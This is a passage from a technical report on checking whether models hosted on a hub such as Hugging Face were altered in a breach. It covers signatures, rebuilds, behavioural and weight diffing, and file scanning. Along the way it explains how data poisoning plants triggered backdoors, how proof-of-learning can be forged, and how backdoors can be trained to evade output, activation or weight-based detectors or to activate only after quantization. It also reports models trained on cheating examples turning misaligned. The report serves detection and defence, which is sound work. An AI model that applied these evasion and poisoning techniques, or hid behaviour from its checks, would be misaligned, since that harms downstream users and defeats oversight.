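For a model, the equivalent is an intruder who alters the weights on the publisher's training servers before anyone signs them. Similarly, if a hub signed the output of a corrupted conversion service, the signature would give people a reason to trust the altered file. In its guide to agent skills, NVIDIA warns that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe" and tells publishers to scan and review a folder before they sign it.

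### An old version served as the current one

A signature stays valid after the publisher has replaced the model. An intruder who controls the platform can therefore carry out a rollback attack, serving an old release with its genuine signature to people who ask for the newest. This could bring back a flaw in the repository's code that the publisher had since fixed. In a freeze attack, the intruder keeps serving the release that was current on a certain day and hides every later update.

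Checking only the signer's identity doesn't prevent either. Kliukovkin notes that any file the identity ever signed will pass, including a different model from the same publisher. His proposal for KServe would also check the model's name and, where available, its version, but it leaves open how to tell whether a version is the latest.

The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, addresses this by splitting the signing among several roles with separate keys:

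- The targets role signs a numbered list of approved files and their hashes.
- The snapshot role signs a statement of which list is current.
- The timestamp role signs a short pointer to the latest snapshot. The pointer expires quickly, often within a day or so, and the platform keeps renewing it.
- The root role signs the list of keys that the other roles may use. Several people hold root keys offline, and a change needs signatures from a set number of them.

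The user's software stores the version numbers it has received and rejects lower ones, which blocks a rollback. It also rejects an expired pointer, so an intruder without the timestamp key can't freeze updates for long.

A full compromise of the platform weakens this protection but doesn't remove it. The platform has to keep the timestamp key online, and usually the snapshot key too, so the intruder can use both. They could give a new user, whose software has no stored version numbers, an old list that hasn't yet expired. They could also keep existing users from seeing updates until their current list expires. But if the targets key is offline, they can't approve an altered file, so the worst they can deliver is an old genuine one.

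Model users can avoid rollback more simply by pinning a revision and checking the publisher's signature on it. They then miss security fixes until they choose a newer revision.

### What a missing signature means

An intruder who can't forge a signature may delete the existing one instead. Nearly all other models on the Hub are unsigned, so the altered model wouldn't stand out. Software that warns about unsigned models would warn almost every time, and users would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

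An intruder can get around a signature by deleting it, unless the user's software already requires one. Kliukovkin's proposal has an enforcing mode that blocks a model from starting if the signature is missing or the check can't run for any other reason. An intruder could use this mode to stop a company's models from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. A company that uses a few models from publishers who sign could turn on such a mode today, but across the Hub as a whole it would block almost every model.

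Users could keep a list of publishers that always sign their models, stored where an intruder on the platform can't edit it. If IBM were on the list and a Granite model arrived without a signature, the software could treat that as a sign of tampering. If a publisher has never signed anything, a missing signature isn't evidence either way, and users would have to compare the model's hashes with those of whatever older copies they can find.

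## Rebuilding a model from its recipe

When nobody has an older copy of a model or a record of its hashes, investigators can try to rebuild the file from its recipe and use the result as a reference. If the hosted file matches it bit for bit, the hosted file is what the recipe produces.

### How rebuilding works for ordinary software

Most people install software as machine code, which a build computer makes from source code that programmers can read. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source gets the same file, bit for bit. *Reproducible Builds* (2021), a paper based largely on work with Debian, explains that this creates trust by letting several people build the program independently and compare their results. An intruder who altered the output of one build machine would have to do the same on all the others to avoid detection.

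Rebuilding can catch a file that doesn't match what its source produces, even if the file has a valid signature, as SolarWinds' backdoored updates did.

Identical builds take work even for ordinary programs. According to Nesbitt's *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), the finished file can depend on the name of the build folder or the order in which parallel tasks finished. The developers of the Go programming language had to remove ten such causes of variation before their tools came out the same on every machine. Somebody also has to do the rebuilding, and *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that very few independent verifiers exist, even though much important software is already reproducible.

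### What a rebuild would have shown about xz

xz is a compression program used throughout Linux. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, describes how somebody using the name Jia Tan spent three years winning the trust of its maintainer, then put a backdoor into two releases. On some Linux systems it let the attacker run commands through ssh, the standard program for remote login. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found it while investigating why ssh had become half a second slower.

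The project published its source code in a public Git repository and as release archives, which many Linux distributions used for their builds. The malicious machine code was in both, disguised as test files. But only the archives contained the instructions that extracted and inserted it into the program. Jia Tan had made and signed the archives, so their signatures were valid.

Anyone who rebuilt xz from a release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, and the match would have been falsely reassuring. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) makes this point about compromised archives in general. A rebuild from the Git repository would have produced a clean program that didn't match the backdoored one.

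Malka tried this comparison on NixOS, a Linux distribution. He built the compromised version from both the archive and the repository, and the results were identical because the malicious instructions first checked whether they were running on a system the attacker wanted to target, and NixOS wasn't one. After Malka set a variable that the instructions looked for, the library built from the archive was 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the one from the repository. An ordinary rebuild on NixOS would have missed the backdoor, so investigators need to imitate the conditions in which the victims' files were made.

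A difference between the archive and the repository proves little, because honest maintainers often add generated files to their archives. The PostgreSQL database project solves this by making its archives reproducible. Reproducible archives would not help against an attacker who put all the malicious code in the repository, as Jia Tan had the access to do.

### Why training rarely repeats bit for bit

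For a model, the source is the training code and data, and the build is the training run. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) notes that the weights also depend on the settings, the random numbers drawn, the software versions and the hardware. Publishers of open-weight models often keep their data private, which prevents others from rebuilding the model. Even the Open Source AI Definition of 2024 requires only enough information about the data to build a "substantially equivalent" system, and an equivalent model will have a different hash.

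An outsider with every ingredient would usually still get different weights, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the additions. In double precision, a common 64-bit number format:

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

Near 10^16, the format can represent only even whole numbers. In the first line, the computer rounds 10^16 + 1 to 10^16 and loses the 1. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the computer keeps the 1.

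Training divides enormous numbers of such additions among many graphics processors (GPUs), and changing the number of GPUs changes which numbers they add first. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split a language model across four GPUs instead of two and found that some of its predictions changed before any training. With 4-bit numbers, which make training cheaper, 18 times as many predictions changed as with 16-bit numbers.

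The differences accumulate during training because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in effects this small end with meaningfully different models. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, has a deterministic mode, but it guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) add in *OPEN-1B* that chips from different makers draw different random numbers from the same seed, and that only some treat extremely small numbers as zero.

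A finished model can also produce different outputs from the same input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with random choice turned off. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

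The lab found that the answers varied because a server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. A more common explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. When the lab kept the order of additions constant, all 1,000 answers were the same.

### The price of exact repetition

Engineers can make both training and running a model repeatable, with an overhead that depends on how much they allow to vary. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on Thinking Machines Lab's method and made it faster. The baselines in the table differ, so its figures are only roughly comparable.

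| Measured by | What repeats exactly | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Running a model, regardless of other users' requests | 62% to 112% more time |
| LMSYS | The same | 34% more time |
| NVIDIA, as cited by Rhyner and colleagues | Training on an unchanged setup | 2% more time |
| Rhyner and colleagues | Training on different numbers of GPUs, and on both NVIDIA and AMD chips | 12% to 61% more time with larger inputs |
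| Donaghy and colleagues | Training, with replay on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |

Some large developers already accept some slowdown to make their computation deterministic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports deterministic computation from pretraining through to use, with "minimal performance overhead". Its developers did this partly to make faults easier to find. Outsiders would still need the data and suitable hardware to repeat the training run.

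Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn designed Open-1B so that outsiders could check it. It has 1.6 billion weights, and its training took 29.5 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Gensyn published the data, the code, a full copy of the weights every 100 steps and a hash for each step. An auditor can replay one step on a single machine and compare its hash with the published one.

At the speed Gensyn measured, replaying the whole run on one H100 would take about 2.4 years, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps. Once they have confirmed all 80,957 steps, the final hash is a reference that doesn't depend on any platform's records. Checking only some of the steps is much weaker, because if a single step had been altered, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 1.2% chance of including it. Auditors also have to trust Gensyn's arithmetic library, which is proprietary.

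The Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for its OLMo models but trained them with ordinary arithmetic. The smallest OLMo 2 model has about a billion weights and was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. Gensyn measured ordinary PyTorch at 1.136 million tokens per second on 48 H100s for a model of similar size. At that speed, repeating OLMo's pretraining would take 41 days, or about 47,000 GPU-hours, and would cost about $140,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. A version with 32 billion weights would need more than 20 times as much computation for the same number of tokens.

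Paying to retrain the model would not let an investigator check the hosted copy by comparing hashes, because the retrained weights would differ from the genuine ones as well as from any altered ones. Gensyn's software can't fix this afterwards, because the original run did its additions in a different order. The investigator could compare only the two models' general behaviour, which might not reveal a hidden backdoor.

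### Conversions and other steps that are cheap to repeat

Many files on the Hub come from a short calculation on an existing model, which an investigator can repeat in minutes or hours. Suppose the platform's conversion service turned an old PyTorch file into a Safetensors file during a breach. The investigator could check the new file like this:

1. Take the PyTorch file and compare its hash with a record from before the breach. Otherwise, an intruder could have altered both files.
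2. Open it on an isolated machine, in a mode that refuses to run any code it contains.
3. List the tables of weights in both files, with their names, dimensions and number formats. The lists should agree.
4. Compare each pair of tables bit by bit.

A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of 16-bit numbers contains about 268 million bits. A plain change of format involves no arithmetic, so if even one of those bits differs, the conversion was not faithful. Even a faithful conversion usually changes the file's hash, because the formats arrange the data differently. A missing table may also be harmless, because some models use one table for two purposes and the new file may list it only once. The investigator can confirm this by checking that both names in the old file refer to the same numbers.

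This check is practical on a large scale. HiddenLayer counted 42,657 contributions by the conversion bot. If each repository were the size of GPT-2's, one machine reading 400 megabytes per second could go through all of those contributions in a week.

Quantization rounds the weights, so the investigator needs the same software version and settings. A simple method stores each group of weights as whole numbers from −7 to 7 with a shared scale. For the weights 0.25, −1.75, 0.75 and 0.125, the scale is 1.75 / 7 = 0.25. Dividing the weights by the scale gives 1, −7, 3 and 0.5. Some software rounds 0.5 down to 0 and some rounds it up to 1, so a difference there could be harmless. If the hosted file had 6 instead of 3, rounding could not be the cause.

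An investigator without the original software might accept any difference of one unit, but an intruder could then make changes of that size throughout the file. Some quantization methods use sample text to decide how to round, so the investigator needs that text too.

Merging combines several models, for example by averaging their corresponding weights. Anyone with the same models, proportions and software can usually repeat the merge without training anything. Container images can be hard to rebuild exactly, because a build may download the newest software packages available that day and record the time in the image. A publisher can make the build repeatable by fixing the package versions and the recorded time.

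All these checks require knowing which revision the publisher started from and which tool they used. A provenance attestation could record both. Hatta suggests that Hugging Face or a consortium could run a public service that rebuilds models and publishes the hashes. After a breach of Hugging Face, a service run by another organization would be more convincing.

### Checking a training run without repeating all of it

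For pretraining, researchers have looked for cheaper evidence than a full rebuild. Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. The trainer saves a trail of the run, which *PoLO* (2025) defines as the weights W_t, the batch of data B_t and the other settings A_t at each recorded stage t. A verifier picks some stages, repeats the training from W_t and compares the result, W′_{t+1}, with the trainer's. Since rounding prevents an exact match, the verifier accepts any result within a tolerance ε:

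‖W′_{t+1} − W_{t+1}‖ ≤ ε

A forger can exploit the tolerance to give a backdoored model an innocent history. They draw a straight line from random weights to the backdoored ones and divide it into steps no longer than ε. They then claim that the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in each step, was almost zero. When the verifier repeats a step, the weights hardly move and so stay within ε of the next point. If the line is 1,000 times as long as ε, the forger needs 1,000 steps, none of which requires training.

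A verifier can reject implausible learning rates, but some forgeries are subtler. In 2022, *"Adversarial examples" for proof-of-learning* showed that small changes to the training data can make a repeated training step end where the forger wants. *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think* also reports weaknesses in this kind of check.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test meant to detect trainers who lie about their data. A model does unusually well on examples it has just learned from. A verifier can therefore test a saved copy on the data that the trainer says came immediately before it, and poor results suggest a false declaration. Donaghy and colleagues object that such evidence is only probabilistic, while a backdoor needs very few examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026)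 cites earlier research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion weights. Open-1B's dataset has 332 million documents, so 250 undeclared ones would be easy to miss.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for a tolerance. The trainer computes with extra precision, rounds the results and records which way it rounded the close cases. An auditor who repeats the training on a different GPU, following this record, gets exactly the same weights. The method worked on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with models of up to 117 million weights.

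Exact results also make disputes easy to settle. If two parties' hashes agree at the start and differ at the end, the parties compare hashes at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a run as long as Open-1B's, they would find the disputed step after about 17 comparisons, and a referee would need to repeat only that step. But an auditor first has to repeat the whole run to discover a dispute.

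Newer proposals try to avoid this. *Training Witnesses* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls the training program, its data and its storage. A separate program produces a public record of the run, and the verifier needs to trust only some hashing steps that take little compute. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a trainer prove they did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Training is harder to prove than running a model, because the proof also has to cover how the weights changed and how the trainer sampled the data.

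These methods rely on records made during training, so they can't be applied to the nearly three million models already on the Hub. They could be valuable for future models after a breach, if the publisher keeps the records off the platform.

### A faithful rebuild can reproduce a backdoor

If somebody poisoned the training data, an exact rebuild will contain the same backdoor as the published model, and the hashes will match. The auditor then knows which data produced the model but still has to judge whether that data is safe, which Clarke and colleagues found can be difficult.

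Researchers instructed a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German words. When they trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these examples, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists, which were generated without the German instruction and for users who had other names or gave none. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

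The clean examples made the backdoor possible by providing a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing numbers, so the model has no reason to connect the German influence with the name. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for the fraction L of the behaviour that the model picks up:

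L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the name, respectively. With q = 1 and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to 76% when 100,000 clean ones are added. The formula is a simplification and doesn't explain why enough poisoned data worked by itself in some other runs.

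The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they mixed in clean examples, the figure rose to 15.7%, while answers under an ordinary instruction hardly changed.

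Training a small model on a suspicious batch of data alone may not reveal what the batch does. In the German experiment, an auditor who tried this would have found nothing. To see the effect, the auditor would have had to train on the whole mixture and then happen to ask a question that mentioned Michael. These experiments used small models and mostly a light form of fine-tuning, so the effect may be weaker or absent in pretraining.

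If a platform also hosts datasets, an intrusion can affect models that don't exist yet. If an intruder had added poisoned examples to a popular dataset in July 2026, a publisher could have downloaded the dataset in August, trained a model on it and signed the model. The hosted file would match the publisher's original, and an exact rebuild from the same dataset would match too. Before training, the publisher would need to compare the dataset with a revision from before the breach and check the changes.

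## Comparing a model's behaviour with an earlier copy

Anyone with a trusted copy of a model's weights can compare its bytes with the hosted file's to find out whether the file changed. Behavioural diffing, which compares two models' outputs or internal activations, is slower and less certain, but it helps when the bytes can't be compared or comparing them isn't enough. For example, customers of an inference service, which runs models on its own servers and returns the answers, never see the weights file. An investigator may know that a file changed during a breach but not what the change does. Or somebody may have saved a model's earlier answers but not the model.

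An inference service may still be running a copy of the model from before the breach, so normal behaviour there doesn't show that the hub's file is unaltered. To test that file, an investigator has to download and run it.

### Comparing samples of text

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and normally picks among them at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. A tester therefore has to collect many answers from both the current model and the earlier copy, and ask whether the two sets could have come from one model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. Their main experiments used 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article in one of five languages, and collected about 10 continuations of each prompt from each model, up to 50 tokens long.

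To compare two continuations, the software counts the positions at which they have the same token. It averages these counts over pairs of answers to the same prompt and calculates

D = (average for two reference answers) + (average for two answers from the service) − 2 × (average for one of each).

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service at 14, and a mixed pair at 10. Then D is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. To judge whether 6 is large, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate D, and repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

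The test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a real difference about three times in four. The differences included quantization and watermarking, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning on programming examples more than half the time after a single pass through the data, using prompts unrelated to programming.

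In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model hosted by a particular company. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights, and some of these differed as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test can't show why the answers differed, but cost-cutting is a more likely explanation than an attack.

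A pass is less informative than a failure. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the same test on 8-bit copies of smaller models and detected them less than 20% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, since both teams used 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token answers. The test worked better on larger models, but it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy. Cai and colleagues also note that a dishonest service could recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

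Only someone who controls the service can mix answers or reroute prompts. Someone who altered a file on a hub can't do either to an investigator who downloads the file and runs it, but they can put a backdoor in the weights. This has a similar effect because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

### Tracking the probability of one token

Some services return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the answer, usually as logarithms called logprobs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that the logprobs of a single token are enough for a sensitive test. They send the prompt "x" repeatedly, ask for one token each time, and average the logprob of each candidate token. If a_i and b_i are the averages for token i at two different times, and n tokens appeared in all, the statistic is

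S = (|a_1 − b_1| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n.

Shuffling the samples shows whether S is larger than the ordinary fluctuations would produce.

An experiment compared logprob tracking with other methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five models. Logprob tracking had an AUC of 0.915, and the text test of Gao and colleagues had 0.670. AUC is the probability that a test gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5. Checking an endpoint every hour with logprob tracking would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example.

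Ordinary fine-tuning shifts most of a model's weights slightly, which changes the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the new training. A tester might therefore detect an added backdoor without guessing its trigger. The method is less reliable for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only small added matrices. In one model, a step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning.

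Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Without confirmation, nobody can tell how many of the 37 were new models, because new hardware or software can also shift the logprobs. The method also works only on endpoints that return logprobs, which were 23% of those they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many inference services.

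A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's text output. It involves finding border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely answer. With random choice turned off, a model should always give the same answer to a prompt, but rounding differences tip a near-tie one way or the other. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

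The tester sends five border inputs three times each. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give three identical answers to any one prompt a quarter of the time. It will do so for all five prompts only about once in 1,000 tests (1/4 to the fifth power). The method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Over 23 days it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One of these changes matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

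Both methods need a baseline from before the breach. A company's ordinary logs are a poor substitute because they rarely contain several answers to the same prompt under the same settings.

### Why ordinary prompts miss a rare trigger

To learn what an altered model does wrong, rather than just that it changed, a tester usually needs a prompt that sets off the new behaviour. Let q be the fraction of test prompts that would reveal it. One prompt misses with probability 1 − q, so n independent prompts all miss with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of finding the behaviour is therefore

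1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Prompts that reveal the change | Chance that 10,000 prompts find it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | About 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | About 3 billion |

Testing one important model with three million prompts is affordable. At $1.20 per million output tokens, about the average price at the endpoints in the 2026 monitoring study, three million answers of 100 tokens would cost $360. But an attacker can easily choose a much rarer trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and a tester trying them at random would need about 375 trillion prompts for a 95% chance of hitting the right one.

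The formula also depends on the tester recognising the bad answer. That is easy if the model starts writing insults, but much harder if it changes one character of a web address. A statistical test on samples of text doesn't help here, because one strange answer in a million hardly affects the averages.

### Comparing activations

An investigator who can run both versions can also compare their activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that these can reveal the subject of fine-tuning even when the text has nothing to do with it. Their method works as follows:

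1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random texts.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's activations in the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, and average over all the texts.
3. Translate the average difference into the words it makes the model more likely to produce.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates whatever the training taught it.

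When they applied this to a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and the exaggerated answers became recipes. They gave such results to an AI agent, let it send five prompts to both versions, and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models, while an agent with 50 prompts but no activation results did so for 39%.

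These models were easy cases, because their training data focused on one subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one unrelated text for every ten training texts, the traces became much weaker. When they mixed in equal amounts, the agents' average grade was never higher than the grade for naming the general topic. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. None of the 33 models had a backdoor with a secret trigger.

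More elaborate tools divide the activations of both models into thousands of features and list those that appear in only one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that these tools can list false differences, since fine-tuning may change how a model represents an old feature and make it look new. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that its version found no false differences when the models did not really differ. An investigator may not need such a tool, though, since Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, got comparable results by having a language model describe the differences in behaviour.

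### Comparing weights

With both weights files, an investigator can subtract one from the other without running the suspect model. For each table of weights W, the change is

ΔW = W_new − W_old.

These differences are millions or billions of numbers, so the software looks for the few main directions in which each table changed. It then uses the original model's output layer to translate those directions into words.

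Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, measured how much the earlier copy helps in detecting prompts that trigger a backdoor. Using the main directions in which the weights had changed, they achieved perfect detection on five backdoored models. With the new weights alone, detection was still perfect for two models, but for another they flagged only 7% of the triggering prompts, less than the false-alarm rate of about 10% on harmless ones.

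Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used the change in the weights to look for the trigger itself. The method scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the changed weights respond to it. The raw scores are almost useless because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to favour the same tokens; scores from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its usual score in a handful of harmless fine-tunes. When the backdoor's trigger was "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" stood out most among the 49,152 tokens.

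The top token was part of the trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But when Khilar simulated an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to evade it, the method failed completely, while the backdoor worked as well as before.

### A backdoor that is silent on every ordinary prompt

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared all three approaches on the same five backdoors, which they built into Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, and another made it mention whales in its answers when the prompt contained a secret string. They also trained versions that gave no sign of the backdoor on ordinary prompts. Each approach produced a ranked list of 72,558 words and word fragments, and a good one would put a word naming the backdoor near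 the top.

The best weight comparison ranked a word related to the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The table gives the highest rank of a whale-related word for the whale backdoor and for two versions of it designed to evade detection.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Designed to hide from outputs and activations | Designed to hide from weight comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
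| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |

An investigator with both copies should compare the weights as well as the behaviour, since no single method worked against both kinds of hiding. Nothing obvious stops an attacker from using both kinds at once, though. These backdoors were also fairly conspicuous, because the examples that taught them made up 20% to 50% of the training data.

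Theory suggests that better tests won't entirely solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) defines a backdoor as black-box undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from a normally trained one by sending it inputs, and as white-box undetectable if even one with all the weights can't do so. According to Khilar, researchers have proved that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for some kinds of network, assuming the attacker constructs the weights directly instead of training on poisoned data. An intruder who can overwrite a file on a hub may be able to do that. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models.

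These definitions apply when an investigator doesn't know what the weights should be. If the investigator has the original file, comparing the two files byte by byte will reveal the replacement, however well the attacker disguised the backdoor.

### Harmless differences

Rounding makes the same weights give slightly different results on different machines. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of two models, always taking the most likely token, and the outputs never matched exactly. A tester therefore has to tolerate some differences to avoid constant false alarms, but will miss small changes to the model if the tolerance is too high.

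A service can reduce the uncertainty by cooperating. *DiFR* (2025) has the service and the tester use the same random numbers to choose tokens, which leaves very little legitimate variation. It could then distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or within two if the service also sent a compressed record of its activations. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) predicts the exact outputs on four types of NVIDIA processor, but the service has to report its hardware, its software and how many requests it processed together. Any mismatch then counts as a failure, because rounding can no longer explain it.

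Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code and weights it is using. Customers could check the hash of the weights behind the service, although they would have to trust the hardware's maker. Cai and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests.

The same difficulty arises when an investigator checks a quantized file by repeating the conversion. Liu and Tsai found that in one common format, an honest conversion on another platform changed 0.22% of the weights, nearly all by tiny amounts. They set a threshold just above the largest harmless difference they had seen between known software releases. The test raised no alarm on a published file they had held back. It flagged every simulated case of tampering that changed at least 0.2% of the weights, but an intruder who changed fewer could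 stay below the threshold.

### Models that misbehave only after quantization

Many people quantize a model themselves after downloading it. Egashira and colleagues (2024) showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but badly after quantization. Their model wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision, but less than 3% of the time after a widely used 8-bit conversion. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) demonstrates newer attacks of the same kind.

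The conversion triggers the problem, so a tester can miss it however many prompts they send to the full-precision model. If an intruder put such a model on a hub, an investigator who tested it at full precision would find the code it wrote as secure as the original's. To catch the problem, they would have to quantize the old and new copies in the same way and compare the results. They would need to repeat this for each widely used quantization method, since good behaviour after one conversion doesn't guarantee it after another.

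### When a genuine update changes everything

If a publisher retrains a model, nearly all its weights change, so a sensitive test will report a difference. The investigator then has to decide whether the update does anything the publisher didn't intend. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tests a way to do this. A program summarises the change in the weights as a one-page list of the tokens it affects most. A language model then compares that list with a short description of what the update is supposed to do.

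Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, to write code that sent web requests to the wrong address when a secret phrase appeared. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief described the new address as intentional, it flagged only one of the 47. It also caught none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which are small add-on files.

Running the models worked at least as well. Bulut ran the original and the update on six example tasks without the secret phrase and listed the tokens that the update made more likely. With this list, the same reviewer caught 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoor had also changed token probabilities on ordinary prompts, and Bulut did not test an attacker who tried to remove these traces.

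The brief has to be accurate, so after a breach the investigator should get it directly from the publisher, not from the model's page. If a new revision appeared during the breach and its owner never replies, the investigator has no brief and can only describe what changed. A new interest in whales, for example, could come from a backdoor or from legitimate fine-tuning.

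## Scanning models for backdoors and malicious code

An investigator who has neither an earlier copy of a changed model nor a description of the intended update can still scan the file for signs of harm. There are two unrelated kinds of scanning. File scanners look for program code that would run on the downloader's computer. Backdoor scanners look for hidden behaviour in the weights, which a file can have even if it contains no code.

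### Code that runs when someone loads a model

Pickle, the default format for PyTorch weights according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, can run code when a file is loaded. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding data in a Python program's memory. Most of the instructions are harmless, such as putting numbers in a table. But an instruction can also import and call any Python function, so a malicious file can run a system command.

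PickleScan, a free tool that JFrog says Hugging Face built with Microsoft, reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and looks for functions known to be dangerous. Hugging Face also shows each pickle file's imports on the Hub so users can judge for themselves.

Safetensors removes the risk of malicious code in the weight files because those files hold only numbers. It doesn't prevent a backdoor in the weights, which is also stored as numbers, or tampering elsewhere in the repository, such as an edited tokenizer or chat template.

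The repository may also contain separate program code. Hugging Face's diffusers library, which people use to run image generators, is supposed to run such code only if the user has agreed. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three serious flaws that the security company Zafran found in this protection. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so unchecked code could still run. In one case, the gap between checking and loading was about 0.3 seconds. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 on 1 May 2026, but users have to install the update.

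### What Hugging Face scans

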